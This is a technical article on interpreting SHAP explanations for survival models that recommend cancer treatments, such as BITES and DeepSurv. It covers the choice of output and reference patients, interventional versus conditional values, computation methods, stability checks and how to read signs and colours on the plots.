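The BITES plots explain log-hazard scores, while its recommendations compare predicted medians, which also depend on the baseline of each arm. Leaving out the baselines can hide the entire reason for a recommendation. Suppose that both branches of the network gave every patient the same score, so that the two plots were identical. The baselines still differ:

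| | Baseline survival reaches 80% | Baseline survival reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | after 2 years | after 7 years |
| With treatment | after 3 years | after 6 years |

A patient with a score of zero follows the baseline curve. The predicted median is 7 years without treatment and 6 years with it, so the model recommends against treatment. A patient with a score of 1.13 has 3.1 times the baseline hazard and reaches 50% survival when the baseline is still at 80%. The medians are 2 years without treatment and 3 years with it, so the model recommends treatment. The difference in prognosis alone reverses the recommendation, but comparing the two plots would show no difference between the treatments.

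Data from real patients provide some evidence that the baselines matter. *Utilizing machine learning to tailor radiotherapy and chemoradiotherapy for low-grade glioma patients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of DeepSurv with identical networks. One version compared the times at which predicted survival fell to 50%, and the other compared the raw scores and ignored the baselines. With the baselines, patients whose treatment matched the recommendation survived 4.1 months longer over five years than the others (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3), after weighting to make the groups similar. With the raw scores, patients whose treatment matched survived 1.0 month less than the others (−4.0 to 2.0). The intervals overlap and the patients were not randomised, but the result is consistent with the mathematics.

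### The difference between the treatment arms

To explain why a patient is predicted to benefit more or less than others, the analyst has to explain the treatment-effect estimate. The analyst calculates the predicted difference between the arms for every combination of features that SHAP evaluates, and treats this difference as the model's output. Features that have the same effect in both arms then cancel out, as Brockschmidt and colleagues describe. In survival analysis, however, a feature can have the same effect in both arms on one scale and different effects on another.

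Take a treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.7 for everyone. On the log-hazard scale, its effect is $\log 0.7 = -0.36$ for every patient, so every feature has a SHAP value of zero. For the survival probability, the rule is

$$S_1(t) = S_0(t)^{0.7}$$

where $S_0$ and $S_1$ are one patient's survival probabilities without and with treatment. A low-risk patient whose five-year survival is 90% without treatment would have 92.9% with it. A high-risk patient would go from 50% to 61.6%. The table gives their gains on four scales, assuming that each patient's hazard is constant over time.

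| Output | Low-risk patient | High-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Five-year survival | +2.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Event-free time within five years | +0.9 months | +4.3 months |
| Median survival | +14.1 years | +2.1 years |

Suppose a single prognostic feature separates the two kinds of patient, and half of the reference population has it. The average gain in five-year survival is then 7.2 points, and the feature gets a SHAP value of +4.3 points for the high-risk patient and −4.3 points for the low-risk one. In a plot of "benefit", the feature would look predictive, although it does not change the hazard ratio.

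On the median scale, the signs are the other way round. The average gain is 8.1 years, and being at high risk now gets −6.0 years. An analyst who explained the gain in five-year survival would conclude that high-risk patients benefit more, and one who explained the gain in median survival would conclude that they benefit less. Both would be correct about the output they had chosen. (The low-risk patient's medians are 33 and 47 years, so in practice they would depend on extrapolation.)

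Even on one scale, the gain from treatment rises with risk and then falls. With a hazard ratio of 0.7, the gain in five-year survival is largest, at about 13 points, for patients who have about a 30% chance of surviving five years without treatment. Patients with a 1% chance gain about 3 points, as do patients with a 90% chance.

A prognostic feature deserves the credit it receives on the survival scale because it affects the absolute benefit of treatment. Treating 100 patients like the high-risk one would prevent about 12 events within five years, compared with about 3 for patients like the low-risk one, and this matters when a treatment has serious side effects. But the larger benefit doesn't imply that the drug acts more strongly on the high-risk patient's tumour. The difference in log hazards is the better output to explain when the question is whether the relative effect varies. When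 the arms have separate baselines, as in BITES, that difference has to include them, and it can change over time.

SHAP values for a difference are also measured from the average benefit, while a recommendation depends on whether the benefit is above zero. The low-risk patient's feature has a SHAP value of −4.3 points, which looks like a reason against treatment, but the model would still recommend treatment because adding this value to the base value of 7.2 points leaves a benefit of 2.9 points. A plot of these values needs to show the base value and the zero line.

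### The model of who gets treated

Analysts often fit a model to observational data to predict which treatment a patient received. SHAP values for this model are in percentage points or log-odds, and they describe how doctors and patients chose treatments. In the German trial, menopausal status influenced who received hormone therapy, so it would probably rank high in such a model even if the therapy worked equally well before and after menopause.

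This explanation helps show where the treated and untreated groups differ and where overlap may be poor, but it doesn't identify the confounders by itself. Brockschmidt and colleagues note that a feature can strongly predict treatment without directly affecting the outcome. If one hospital prescribes a drug more often than another, hospital would get high SHAP values for treatment, whether or not the hospitals' patients differ in prognosis.

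### How studies of brain and head and neck cancer explained recommendations

A group centred on Tongji University in Shanghai has applied BITES and modified versions of it to several cancers, using patients from SEER, a US cancer registry. The group explains the survival prediction and the treatment recommendation separately. For the prediction, they use SurvSHAP(t) and count how many patients have each feature ranked first, second and so on. For the recommendation, they examine which patients the model recommends each treatment for.

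Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning and causal inference regarding surgical options for patients with low‐grade gliomas*, studied whether to remove all or part of a brain tumour. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the model's recommendation from the patient's features, then calculated SHAP values for the regression. The 2024 study of radiotherapy for the same kind of tumour also fitted a regression to its model's recommendations, but reported odds ratios instead of SHAP values.

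Two further papers, both by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), did the same for glioblastoma, a more aggressive brain tumour. *Optimizing adjuvant treatment options for patients with glioblastoma* compared radiotherapy with chemoradiotherapy. *Individualized survival prediction and surgery recommendation for patients with glioblastoma* compared complete removal of the tumour with a more extensive operation.

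Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized treatment recommendations for patients with locally advanced head and neck squamous*, used probability differences instead of a regression. They weighted patients with and without a given characteristic to make the two groups similar in other respects, then calculated the difference in how often the model recommended surgery. Being older than 60 raised the probability of a surgery recommendation by 29 percentage points, and having a tumour in the tonsil raised it by 41.

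| Treatment choice | Leading features for predicted survival | Features linked to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade glioma: partial or complete removal | Tumour confined to its original site | Age, tumour location, cell type |
| Low-grade glioma: radiotherapy or chemoradiotherapy | Cell type | Age, overlapping lesion, tumour crossing the midline |
| Glioblastoma: radiotherapy or chemoradiotherapy | Extent of surgery, marriage | Age, sex, spread to the ventricles |
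| Glioblastoma: complete or more extensive removal | Tumour confined to its original site, side of the brain, age | Tumour location and size, age, sex |
| Head and neck cancer: chemoradiotherapy or surgery | Extent of the main tumour | Tumour in the tonsil, age, overall stage |

The two kinds of explanation mostly identify different features, as Brockschmidt and colleagues' classification suggests they would, but they are easy to confuse. Zhu and colleagues, discussing radiotherapy for low-grade glioma, refer to the "critical role of histology in determining the model's recommendations". Histology, the tumour's cell type, ranked first in the SurvSHAP(t) analysis of predicted survival, but the features they highlight from the regression on the recommendations are age, overlapping lesions and tumours that cross the midline.

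A SurvSHAP(t) plot cannot explain a recommendation, because it depends only on the predicted survival curves, and different rules can turn the same curves into different recommendations. In the study of glioblastoma surgery, Zhu and colleagues applied two rules to the same curves, one comparing the times at which survival falls to 50% and the other comparing restricted survival time over five years. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendation survived 5.9 months longer over five years than the others under the first rule, and 2.5 months longer under the second, so the rules must have given some patients different recommendations. The SurvSHAP(t) plots for those patients would be the same under both rules.

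A second regression does address the recommendation, but it treats a patient with a predicted gain of one week the same as a patient with a predicted gain of three years, because both get the same recommendation. It also describes the model only as far as it reproduces the model's choices, so an analyst should report how often the two agree. If the model rarely recommends one of the treatments, the regression has few examples of that recommendation to fit, and its estimates can be imprecise. In Zhu and colleagues' study of radiotherapy for glioblastoma, BITES recommended radiotherapy alone for only 55 of 4,089 test patients, and the odds ratio for spread to the ventricles was 0.10 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.92). In the glioblastoma surgery study, a tumour in the middle temporal lobe had an odds ratio of 72 (confidence interval 2 to 2,679). These intervals describe uncertainty about the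 pattern in the model's recommendations, not about whether the patients would benefit.

All these models calculate a predicted benefit for each patient before turning it into a recommendation, and the analysts could have applied SHAP to that number directly. For BITES, it would be the difference between the two predicted median survival times. For the head and neck model, it would be the difference in months survived within five years. Zhang and colleagues based that model on restricted survival time because the arms have different baseline hazards.

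| Question | Output to explain | Unit of the SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this patient's hazard higher than that of others on the same treatment? | Log-hazard score in one arm | Log hazard (+0.3 means 1.35 times the hazard) |
| Why is this patient's chance of being event-free at five years below average? | Five-year survival probability in one arm | Percentage points |
| How do the contributions change during follow-up? | Survival curve in one arm, with SurvSHAP(t) | Percentage points at each time |
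| Why is this patient's predicted median short? | Median survival in one arm, with SHAP or median-SHAP | Months or years |
| Does the relative effect of treatment differ for this patient? | Difference in log hazards between the arms, including their baselines | Log hazard ratio |
| Why is this patient's predicted benefit larger or smaller than average? | Difference between the arms in the quantity that the recommendation compares | Percentage points, months or years |
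| Which kinds of patients does the model recommend treatment for? | The recommendation itself, with a second regression or probability differences | Log-odds or percentage points |
| Which features influenced the treatment that patients received? | Model of who gets treated | Log-odds or percentage points |

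## Choosing the reference population and computing the values

After choosing an output, the analyst has to decide which patients to compare with, how to fill in unknown features and which algorithm to use. These decisions change the SHAP values but not the prediction or recommendation for the patient.

### The comparison patients

Take a model with a single feature, in which being post-menopausal adds 0.6 to the log-hazard score. A post-menopausal patient always has a score of 0.6, but the attribution depends on the reference population:

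| Reference population | Base value | Attribution for menopausal status | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pre-menopausal, half post-menopausal | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pre-menopausal only | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Post-menopausal only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The zero in the last row means that this patient does not differ from the reference patients in menopausal status, not that the model ignores it. Ter-Minassian and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that multiplies one feature by 1,000 and adds a second feature, where both features average zero. For a patient with values of 0 and 1, the first feature gets an attribution of 0 and the second gets 1. Similarly, age can get an attribution near zero for a patient of average age, even if the model relies heavily on age.

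The reference population should be the group we want to compare the patient with. For example, to explain why a patient's risk differs from that of others facing the same treatment decision, the analyst should use patients who face that decision. The choice of dataset can also affect the attributions. Switching between the Rotterdam and German patients would barely change the attributions for menopausal status, because the two groups are almost equally likely to be post-menopausal, but it could change those for grade, because only the German data include grade 1 tumours.

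### Separate reference patients for each treatment arm

With one model per arm, it is natural to explain each model using the patients who received that treatment. This can create an apparent treatment interaction where none exists. Suppose that being post-menopausal adds 0.6 to the score in both arms, so that the hazard ratio for treatment doesn't depend on menopausal status. In the subset of the German trial described earlier, 69% of treated and 48% of untreated patients were post-menopausal. Using these groups as references gives:

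| Patient | Untreated arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Post-menopausal | +0.31 | +0.19 |
| Pre-menopausal | −0.29 | −0.41 |

Menopause now seems less harmful with hormone therapy, but only because more of the treated reference patients are post-menopausal. Schrod and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction between their two plots, so anyone reproducing them should use the same reference patients for both branches. In a model without interactions between features, a mismatch in reference patients shifts all the dots for a feature by the same amount, here 0.13, so the distance between post-menopausal and pre-menopausal patients remains 0.6 in both arms.

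Where overlap is poor, sharing reference patients means the treated model has to make predictions for kinds of patients who rarely received the treatment, and those predictions may be unreliable. But the recommendation already relies on such predictions, so using separate references would only hide the problem.

### Interventional and conditional SHAP

When features are correlated, the attributions also depend on how the software fills in the unknown ones. Interventional SHAP takes them from the whole reference population, whatever the patient's known values are. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, takes them only from patients who share the known values. In symbols, with $x_S$ for the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown ones,

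$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Suppose that half of the reference patients are older and post-menopausal, and the other half are younger and pre-menopausal. The model uses only age, adding 0.6 to the score of older patients. For an older, post-menopausal patient, the averages are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
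|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Age | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Menopausal status | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The methods differ only in the third row, where only the patient's menopausal status is known. Conditional SHAP draws her age from patients with the same status, who are older, while interventional SHAP draws it from all patients. Averaging over the two orders gives interventional values of +0.3 for age and 0 for menopausal status. The conditional values are +0.15 each, although the model never uses menopausal status.

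Langbein and colleagues proved a general version of this result for survival models in 2026. Their theorem concerns a feature that has no effect on the log hazard but is correlated with a feature whose effect changes over time. Fixing the first feature and drawing the others from the whole population leaves the average log hazard unchanged, so its interventional credit is zero. Drawing the others from patients who share its value changes the mix of patients, so its conditional credit can be non-zero and can vary over time. An analyst could therefore mistake a feature with no effect for one with a time-dependent effect. (The theorem says that any dependence between the features produces non-zero credit. Strictly, the dependence also has to change the average log hazard, which it need not do if, for example, it only affects how spread out the second feature is.)

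Langbein and colleagues use the interventional version because they want to describe the model rather than the data. If the model ignores a feature, its interventional SHAP value is exactly zero on every scale, so this version is suitable for finding out which inputs the model used for a recommendation.

Its weakness is that it runs the model on patients who don't exist. In the example, it fills in a younger age for a post-menopausal patient, a combination absent from the training data. Suppose the model gave such a patient a score of 2. No real patient's prediction would change, but the average score when only menopausal status is known would rise from 0.3 to 1.3. The older patient's attributions would become −0.2 for age and +0.5 for menopausal status. Ter-Minassian and colleagues base median-SHAP on conditional values for this reason, and add that avoiding impossible patients makes the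 explanations harder to manipulate.

Interventional values can also differ between models that make the same predictions. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe how models with nearly identical accuracy can rely on different features. In the example, three models would fit the data equally well:

| Weight on age | Weight on menopausal status | Interventional SHAP (age, menopausal status) | Conditional SHAP (age, menopausal status) |
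|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.3, 0 | +0.15, +0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.15, +0.15 | +0.15, +0.15 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0, +0.3 | +0.15, +0.15 |

Conditional SHAP gives the same answer for all three, but it cannot show which feature a model uses. It is also harder to compute, because the analyst must estimate how the unknown features are distributed for every set of known values, and few patients may share a given set.

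For explaining recommendations, interventional SHAP is the better default, with closely related features treated as one. If age and menopausal status become known together, the pair gets +0.3 under both methods and for all three models. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* also recommends grouping highly correlated features. Grouping gives up the division of credit between age and menopausal status, which data like these cannot settle anyway. (Causal Shapley values, a third approach, require assumptions about which features influence which.)

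### Exact, tree, kernel and gradient methods

Computing SHAP values exactly requires averaging predictions for every subset of the features. BITES has six features, so there are 64 subsets. Explaining one branch for all 686 German patients, with the same 686 as the reference population, takes 64 × 686 × 686, or about 30 million, predictions. This would take less than an hour at the rate reported in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where about 920 million predictions took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so models with dozens of features need a faster method.

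Tree SHAP is a faster way to compute SHAP values for random forests and boosted trees. Only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect whether a patient reaches it, so the algorithm can work through the tree instead of through every subset of features. Given a set of reference patients, it computes exact interventional values. Without one, it weights each branch by the number of training patients who went down it, which only roughly approximates conditional values. The output being explained has to be a sum or average over trees, which is true of a boosted Cox model's log-hazard score but not of a survival probability calculated from that score.

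Kernel SHAP works with any model. It evaluates a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the average predictions, with one coefficient per feature. A subset $S$ of the $p$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}$$

so subsets with almost none or almost all of the features count most. With every subset included, the coefficients equal the SHAP values. Langbein and colleagues found a kernel method the most accurate of the approximations they tested on survival datasets with 10 to 16 features, but it was unstable with only 64 subsets. Their test also estimated pairwise interactions, and with 10 features there are already 55 single and pairwise effects to estimate.

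For neural networks, Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, propose GradSHAP(t). At each time point, the method:

1. draws a reference patient $\tilde x$ and moves in a straight line from that patient's features to those of the patient being explained;
2. measures, at random points along the line, how steeply the prediction changes with each feature;
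3. multiplies each slope by the difference between the two patients in that feature, and averages over points and reference patients.

In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the position along the line,

$$\phi_j(t) \approx E_{\tilde x,\,\alpha}\left[(x_j - \tilde x_j)\,\frac{\partial f(t \mid \tilde x + \alpha(x - \tilde x))}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

In simulations, GradSHAP(t) was much faster than the sampling-based SurvSHAP(t), especially with many features, and the two methods ranked five features almost identically. The accuracy measure in these tests only checks whether the attributions add up to the right total, and they can do so even when they are divided between features differently from SHAP's. For the function $x_1^2 x_2$, with a reference patient at (0, 0) and a patient at (1, 1), exact SHAP gives each feature 1/2. The gradient method gives 2/3 and 1/3, which also add up to 1. The line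 it follows between two patients can also pass through impossible values, such as halfway between pre-menopausal and post-menopausal.

Some gradient methods use a single reference point instead, often with every feature set to zero. Langbein and colleagues warn that zero may have a clinical meaning. In the breast cancer data, every patient has at least one cancerous lymph node, so a patient aged zero with no cancerous nodes is a poor comparison.

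### Variation between runs

Many analysts save time by using a random sample of reference patients, and the attributions then depend on the sample. Hwang and colleagues measured this variation in a diabetes dataset of 392 women with eight features. They kept a neural network fixed and explained its predictions for 79 held-out patients five times, drawing 100 new reference patients each time. The top-ranked feature changed at least once for 14% of the patients, and the three highest-ranked features differed in 26% of comparisons between pairs of runs for the same patient. The corresponding figures for conditional SHAP were somewhat lower, at 10% and 14%, but the two methods used different sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

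With all 313 training patients as the reference population, the disagreement between runs fell to about zero, so sampling error is avoidable for a dataset of this size. A common alternative is to replace the reference patients with a few cluster centres, which makes repeated runs consistent, but the results can still be wrong. For a decision tree trained on a large credit dataset, the top three features differed from those computed with the full reference population in 89% of comparisons when cluster centres were used, and in 6% when random samples were used.

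### Variation between refitted models

Even exact SHAP values describe only one fitted model. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP's mathematical guarantees assume a fixed model, and attributes part of the change in feature rankings after refitting to how boosted trees are trained. Hwang and colleagues found that on their two small datasets, retraining with a new random seed generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the reference patients did, while the reverse held on their two large ones. They used the same training patients each time, so their test does not measure the uncertainty that comes from which patients were recruited.

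Zuo, Yang and Zhao tested survival models in this way, using gene activity data from 6,248 patients with 15 types of cancer. In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* (2026), they trained 50 neural networks per cancer type on different subsets of the patients and compared the 100 highest-ranked genes in each explanation. They measured agreement with the Kuncheva index, which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for chance agreement. In low-grade glioma, the median index for DeepSHAP, a fast SHAP approximation for neural networks, was just above 0.41. The lists were drawn from 2,000 genes, so two lists typically shared about 44 of their 100 genes.

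Zuo and colleagues argue that stable explanations are more likely to reflect real biology, because stability correlated with the number of genes linked to survival. But stability can't reveal a bias that affects every refit. If doctors chose who received hormone therapy for unrecorded reasons related to prognosis, the same false pattern could appear each time.

Rankings are sometimes more stable. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports that each of the top five features stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 bootstrap samples (samples drawn with replacement) from only 165 children. However, it describes computing SHAP values for the best model in each sample without mentioning a refit, and resampling patients under a fixed model is a much easier test of stability than refitting the model each time. The rankings are also averages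 over all patients, which tend to be steadier than the ranking for a single patient.

The prediction itself can change too. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) compared a neural network's predictions with those of networks refitted to bootstrap samples. For patients in the Framingham heart study, the original predictions differed from the median refitted prediction by 8.8 percentage points on average. An explanation of such a prediction may account for a difference that would not have appeared if the model had been trained on another sample of patients.

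Refitting also matters for noise features. Interventional SHAP gives zero credit to a feature that the model ignores, but fitted models seldom ignore a feature completely. If 62% of the 339 treated Rotterdam patients had an event, as in the whole group, a Cox model fitted to them would have a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{210}$, or 0.14, for the coefficient of a useless feature that half of them have. By chance alone, the feature's attributions could easily reach 0.14 in either direction, and in the larger untreated arm they would reach about 0.07. A flexible network could produce larger values, and the difference between the arms could look like a treatment interaction.

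### Checks to run and report

An analyst can test most of these problems directly:

- Confirm that the base value and the attributions add up to the prediction. This catches coding errors and poor approximations, but not a wrong division of credit.
- Report the output, the reference patients and their number, the algorithm, and whether the values are interventional or conditional. State whether both treatment arms used the same reference patients.
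- If the calculation involves sampling, repeat it at least five times and enlarge the sample until the leading features stop changing. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting each feature's median attribution, its range of values and ranks, and how often it reaches the top three. For one loan applicant whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, no feature reached the top three in more than three of five runs.
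- Refit the model, including any tuning, to at least 100 bootstrap samples, keeping the same reference patients throughout. Report an interval for each attribution and how often its sign changes. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) also asks how often a patient's classification flips, which here means counting how often the recommendation changes.
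- Explain patients whom the model did not train on. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* does this with 50 cross-validation splits, averages each patient's SHAP values over the models that had not seen that patient, and reports how often each feature ranks in the top five.
- Add a column of random numbers to the data and refit. If a clinical feature's attributions are no larger than those of the random column, they are not evidence that the feature matters.
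- Compare the results with correlated features separate and grouped. If the credit moves between age and menopausal status but their total stays the same, report only the total.
- Change the patient's features slightly, for example by adding a year of age or one lymph node, and see whether the explanation still holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that whoever supplies an explanation should state how robust it is and which conclusions it supports, so that users don't have to work this out for themselves.

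## Reading signs, colours and sizes

A red mark on a SHAP plot can stand for something harmful, something helpful or merely a large number. Which one it is depends on the type of plot and on the output that the analyst explained, so it helps to read every plot in the same order:

1. Find the output: a log-hazard score, a survival probability, a survival time or something else.
2. Decide whether a higher output is worse for the patient.
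3. Find the base value and the reference population behind it.
4. Read the sign. A positive SHAP value moves the prediction above the base value, and a negative one moves it below.
5. Check what the colours mean on this type of plot, and only then read them.

The axis label should show which model output the SHAP values explain, but it is often just "SHAP value". Several clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found the labels and units unclear until someone explained them.

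### When a positive value is bad for the patient

A positive value is bad for the patient on the log-hazard scale, where it means a higher hazard, but good when the output is a survival probability or survival time. The post-menopausal patient in the earlier example had an attribution for menopausal status of +0.3 on the log-hazard scale and −7.4 percentage points on the five-year survival scale, and both represent the same disadvantage. The meaning of the sign also depends on the output for treatment-effect estimates. A positive value means a larger benefit than average if the output is survival with treatment minus survival without it, but a smaller benefit if the output is the treated log hazard minus the untreated one.

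Some papers leave it unclear whether a positive SHAP value means higher risk or longer survival. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an accelerated failure time model, which predicts the time until the event. A higher output from such a model normally means longer survival, but the paper's captions describe positive SHAP values as higher risk. The captions can be right only if the sign of the model's usual output was reversed for the plots.

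A reader can check whether a plot shows risk by looking at a feature whose effect is known. In Chen and colleagues' plot, patients with the most lymph node involvement are mainly on the right and those with none mainly on the left, so the plot probably shows risk. However, a reader who works out the direction this way can't also use the lymph node dots as evidence that the model agrees with clinical knowledge.

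A negative value on a hazard plot means only that the patient is better off than the reference population in that respect, not that the feature is protective. Moncada-Torres, van Maaren and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions and provide insights*, fitted a Cox model to 36,658 Dutch breast cancer patients. Compared with grade 1, the hazard was 1.13 times as high for grade 2 and 1.37 times as high for grade 3. With all these patients as the reference population, the attributions would be −0.16 for grade 1, −0.03 for grade 2 and +0.16 for grade 3. Grade 2 would therefore get a negative value even though its hazard is higher than that of grade 1.

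The sign also depends on which other features are in the model. In Chen and colleagues' data, patients whose tumours had oestrogen receptors had 0.70 times the hazard of other patients. Once their Cox model included hormone therapy and other features, the ratio became 2.31. Patients with these receptors are the ones who normally get hormone therapy, and the model credits the therapy with a large reduction in hazard. Using their training patients as the reference, that Cox model would give:

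| Patient | Oestrogen receptors | Hormone therapy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has receptors, had therapy | +0.28 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| No receptors, no therapy | −0.56 | +0.80 | +0.24 |

The patient who has the receptors does better overall, even though the first column alone makes the receptors look harmful. Features this closely linked should be read together.

### What red means on each plot

In a beeswarm plot, colour shows the feature's value, with red for high and blue for low, while horizontal position shows the SHAP value. In a waterfall plot, colour instead shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the plot starts from the base value at the bottom, and each row then moves the prediction up (red) or down (blue). The feature's own value is in grey text beside its name. By default, the plot has at most ten rows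 and merges the smallest contributions into one row.

The documentation's example is a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One person's capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted probability, so its bar is blue. Surprisingly, across many people, small capital gains lower the model's prediction more than having no gain does. A waterfall plot explains only one prediction, so it can't show how that prediction would change if the feature's value were larger or smaller.

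Some published papers mix up the two colour schemes. *Prediction of acute respiratory infections using machine learning techniques in Amhara Region* correctly explains that red dots in its beeswarm plot represent high feature values, but adds that red dots mean infection is more likely. The second claim is true only for features whose high values increase the risk, because the red dots for a protective feature are on the left.

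*Machine learning for predicting neoadjuvant chemotherapy effectiveness using ultrasound radiomics features* describes red in its beeswarm plot as a positive impact on the chance that chemotherapy clears the cancer before surgery. It also reports that patients without oestrogen receptors were more likely to respond. If the plot codes having receptors as 1, those patients are the blue dots on the right, and reading red as a positive impact would lead to the opposite conclusion. The reported finding is plausible, since an earlier study that the paper cites found a complete response in 36% of patients without the receptors and 2% of those with them.

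Red can be good in one panel and bad in the next, even when it consistently means a positive contribution. Langbein and colleagues drew two network diagrams for one breast cancer patient at 4.24 years, with circles for features and lines for interactions between them. The left diagram explains the survival probability, so red means better survival. The right diagram explains the probability that the event happens at that time, and they describe red there as accelerating risk. Most effects therefore have opposite colours in the two diagrams.

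The right-hand diagram needs extra care, because a high probability of an event at one time does not always mean a poor prognosis. A patient with a constant hazard of 0.1 per year has a 6.4% chance of having the event during the fifth year. With a hazard of 0.5 the chance is only 5.3%, because the event has an 86% chance of happening before that year begins. A feature that raises the hazard can therefore get a negative SHAP value for a late time.

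Other software uses other colours. The R package shapr, for example, shows high feature values in light red, middle values in yellow and low values in green by default, according to *plot.shapr*. Green means only that the value is low, despite the resemblance to a traffic light. Users can change these colours.

### How coding decides which patients are red

The software colours patients according to the numbers the analyst used to code each category. If 1 stands for post-menopausal and 0 for pre-menopausal, post-menopausal patients are red. Reversing the code makes them blue but leaves their SHAP values unchanged, if the model makes the same predictions. With grade coded from 1 to 3, grade 1 is blue, grade 2 is purple and grade 3 is red.

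Some analysts split a feature into separate yes-or-no columns. Chen and colleagues report red dots both for patients with no affected lymph nodes and for patients with many, which suggests that each stage has its own column. Red in the "no affected nodes" column means the patient has no affected nodes, which is favourable. If the stages shared one column coded from 0 to 3, patients with no affected nodes would be blue. With separate columns, a patient's attribution for lymph node stage is the sum of the attributions for all the stage columns.

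Colours mean little when a feature's categories have no order. Moncada-Torres and colleagues recorded tumour type as ductal, lobular, mixed or other. If someone coded these from 1 to 4 in one column, "other" tumours would be red, and lobular and mixed tumours would be shades of purple, even though they don't fall between ductal and "other" on any scale.

### Converting sizes into hazard ratios

The exponential of a SHAP value on the log-hazard scale is a hazard multiplier. The last column below shows the resulting chance of being event-free at five years for a patient whose chance would otherwise be 80%.

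| SHAP value | Hazard multiplier | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 87% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% |
| +0.1 | 1.11 | 78% |
| +0.5 | 1.65 | 69% |
| +1 | 2.72 | 55% |

Adding SHAP values is equivalent to multiplying their hazard multipliers. Values of +1 and −0.5 sum to +0.5, which corresponds to a multiplier of 2.72 × 0.61 ≈ 1.65. In the table, this multiplier raises the five-year risk from 20% to 31%, which is about 1.5 times as high, because it multiplies the hazard rather than the probability of the event by a given date.

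The multiplier compares the patient with someone at the base value in the same treatment arm. A patient at the base value has a lower hazard than the average for the reference population, because the base value is an average of log hazards, not of hazards. If half of the reference patients have a score of 0 and half have a score of 2, the base value is 1, or 2.72 times the baseline hazard, while the average hazard is 4.19 times the baseline.

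A SHAP value also differs from the hazard ratio in a table of Cox results. As Krzyziński and colleagues explain, the hazard ratio is for one extra unit of the feature, while the SHAP value depends on how far the patient is from the average. In the Dutch model, each year of age raises the hazard by only 5.5%. But a patient aged 70 is about ten years older than average, so their SHAP value for age is +0.52, or 1.69 times the hazard.

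Bar charts of feature importance usually show the average absolute SHAP value, which drops the sign and depends on how common a feature is. If a share $p$ of patients has a yes-or-no feature with weight $b$, the average is $2|b|p(1-p)$. In Chen and colleagues' Cox model, tumours of any size that have grown into the chest wall or skin (stage T4) have 5.7 times the hazard of the smallest tumours (T1), while T2 tumours have 1.8 times. Only 8 of the 861 training patients had T4 tumours and 513 had T2, so if each stage had its own column, the averages would be 0.03 for T4 and 0.29 for T2. The SHAP value for an individual patient's tumour stage would be +1.73 for T4 and +0.24 for T2.

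Krzyziński and colleagues offer a normalised version of SurvSHAP(t), which divides each value by the sum of all the absolute values at that time. For the patient in the earlier example, menopausal status has a normalised value of about −0.75 at one, five and fifteen years, although its unnormalised value grows from −2.3 to −10.8 percentage points. A normalised value of −0.75 means that the variable accounts for three quarters of the total absolute attribution, not that it lowers survival by 75 percentage points.

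### Reading the BITES plots

The beeswarm plots by Schrod and colleagues explain log-hazard scores, so dots to the right of zero represent patients whose feature value raises their predicted hazard.

For lymph nodes, a red dot near +1 represents a patient with many cancerous nodes, which multiply the hazard by about 2.72 relative to the base value. A blue dot near −0.5 represents a patient with few nodes and a multiplier of about 0.61. The two SHAP values differ by 1.5, so if everything else contributed equally, the first patient would have about 4.5 times the hazard of the second.

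Menopausal status has only two values, so its dots are either fully red or fully blue. With post-menopausal coded as 1, the post-menopausal patients are the red dots on the right in the plot without hormone therapy. Estimating the hazard ratio between the two groups requires both colours. If the features do not interact and the plotted patients are also the reference population, each feature's SHAP values average zero. About 58% of the German patients were post-menopausal, so if each of them had a SHAP value of +0.30, each pre-menopausal patient would have −0.41. The hazard ratio would then be $e^{0.71}$, or about 2.0. Using only the red dots would give $e^{0.30}$, or about 1.35.

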